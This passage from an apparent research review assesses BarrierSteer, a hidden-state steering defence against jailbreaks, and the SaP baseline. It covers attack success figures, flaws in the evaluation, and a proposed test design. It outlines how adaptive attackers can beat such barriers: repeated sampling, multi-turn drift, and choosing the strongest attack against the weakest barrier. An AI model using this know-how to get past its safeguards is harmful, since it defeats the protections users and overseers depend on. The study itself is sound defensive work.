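| Ministral-8B | 1.7% | 23.91% | 14% | 70% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.8% | 5.35% | 100% | 63% |

Tran and colleagues attribute the gap to testing on new behaviours, which is probably the main reason for the gap on ordinary attacks. But their split is also more lenient in one way, because they trained SaP on every ordinary attack method, while the original SaP paper used only the three strongest. Their experiment tests new behaviours and the original tests new ordinary attacks, but neither tests both together.

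The choice of training attacks could also explain why SaP had no effect on Llama in the re-run. In the original experiment, the three strongest attacks on Llama succeeded about 18% of the time on average, so the training data would have contained a fair number of unsafe answers. With all nine attacks, fewer than 4% of the hidden states were unsafe, and a polytope can fit such data quite well by enclosing nearly everything.

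The steering settings also differ. Tran and colleagues set λ, the weight on violations, to 2 by default instead of choosing it for each model. They also divided the distance term by the number of coordinates, which reduces the penalty for long moves, so the values of λ aren't directly comparable. SaP's full objective has a second weight, which rewards moving further inside facets that the state already satisfies. For Qwen, this weight was originally 5,000, but the re-run used 0.0001. Tran and colleagues found that changing λ makes little difference, but they tested this only on Gemma, which Chen and colleagues never used.

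Because of these differences, the re-run doesn't test SaP quite as its developers ran it, though that doesn't make it deliberately unfair. There is also a smaller inconsistency on Gemma, where the summary gives SaP's average as 8.00% but its results on the nine attacks average 9.96%.

The adaptive results are harder to reconcile. The attack's success rate against SaP rose from almost zero to three in four on Llama, but fell on Qwen. In the original experiment, the adaptive success rate with SaP was identical across five training runs on every model, which would be odd if the attack had been optimised afresh against five different polytopes. The original test may have reused prompts, which would make it closer to an ordinary attack. Whatever the reason, the two sets of figures can't both describe how well SaP resists a determined attacker, and it is safer to rely on the less favourable set.

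### One judge for training and testing

BarrierSteer uses the same HarmBench classifier to label its training answers and to judge whether the defended model's answers are harmful. If the classifier misses some kind of harmful answer, the barrier will learn to allow it, and the test will count it as harmless.

The classifier flags 51% of the undefended Ministral's answers as harmful. If it misses one harmful answer in twenty, nearly another 3% of the answers are harmful but unflagged. In training, those answers would count as examples of safe behaviour. A barrier that learned these labels perfectly would let such answers through, yet the test would record an attack success rate of zero.

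A second judge, trained on different data, would catch some of these cases. It could also check for the opposite problem, that steering might change the wording of harmful answers so that the first classifier misses them. Tran and colleagues already use a separate language model to judge XSTest, so this would take little extra work. Having people read a few hundred answers would be better, especially where the two judges disagree.

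A judge that sorted answers into harmful, refused, incoherent, and both safe and useful would also show how much of each defence's success comes from breaking the model, as SaP may have done with Ministral.

### Larger models, other languages and longer conversations

All four models in the main experiment date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest, Gemma, has 9 billion parameters. BarrierSteer needs access to hidden states, so outside researchers can't test it on closed models, but they could test it on much larger open ones. The results so far give little basis for predicting how well it would work on those. Gemma had the best result against ordinary attacks and the worst against the adaptive one, but the four models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

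Tran and colleagues leave multilingual and multi-turn tests to future work. Both could be difficult for a barrier trained on HarmBench. A request in another language may produce hidden states unlike those in training, and it's unclear whether the barrier would classify them as safe, unsafe or some of each.

Hu, Robey and Liu argue that defences which work on single prompts fail when an attacker leads the model towards harm over several turns. Even their own conversation barrier worked better against some new attacks than others. BarrierSteer checks every token the model writes, and each hidden state depends on the conversation so far, so it could in principle detect a gradual move towards harm. But its training examples are single requests, and an answer that is harmful only in combination with earlier ones may look harmless by itself.

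The tests also use only one answer per prompt, generated by always picking the most likely token. Most deployed models sample their tokens instead, so an attacker can repeat a prompt and may get a different answer. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What a convincing test would contain

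The developers would fix α, κ and every other setting on one group of behaviours, using the same rule for each model, and then test once on another group. They would also hold back whole attack methods, so that the test included both new requests and new ways of making them. They would choose SaP's settings by the same procedure.

Most of the effort should go into the adaptive attack. The difference between 53% and 70% is less than two standard errors with 50 prompts, but would be about five with 400. Researchers should use more than one kind of attack, start each afresh against every trained barrier, and make several attempts per prompt. They should then report the success rate of the best attack on the weakest barrier, alongside the average, because a developer deploys one barrier and an attacker can choose the method.

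The researchers should record b before and after each edit for every successful attack. If b stays positive throughout, the barrier failed to detect the danger and needs better training data or a different shape. If b turns negative and the answer is still harmful, the problem is in the correction or in how the later layers process it.

Two baselines would show how much the control rule contributes. The first applies a push of the same length in a random direction whenever the barrier fires. The second runs the steering code with no push, which would also solve the GSM8K puzzle. The same runs should also cover over-refusal and ordinary long answers, at the same α, and the harmless prompts should include conversations and languages other than English.

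Finally, curved boundaries should be compared with a flat one. Linear probes did worse than neural barriers in the WildGuardMix experiment, but that experiment measured only harmful answers, at a steering strength that may have disrupted nearly all answers. A better comparison would train both kinds of barrier on the same states, steer with the same rule and adjust α until both refuse the same share of safe prompts. The curved barrier would be worth using if it then let through fewer adaptive attacks.
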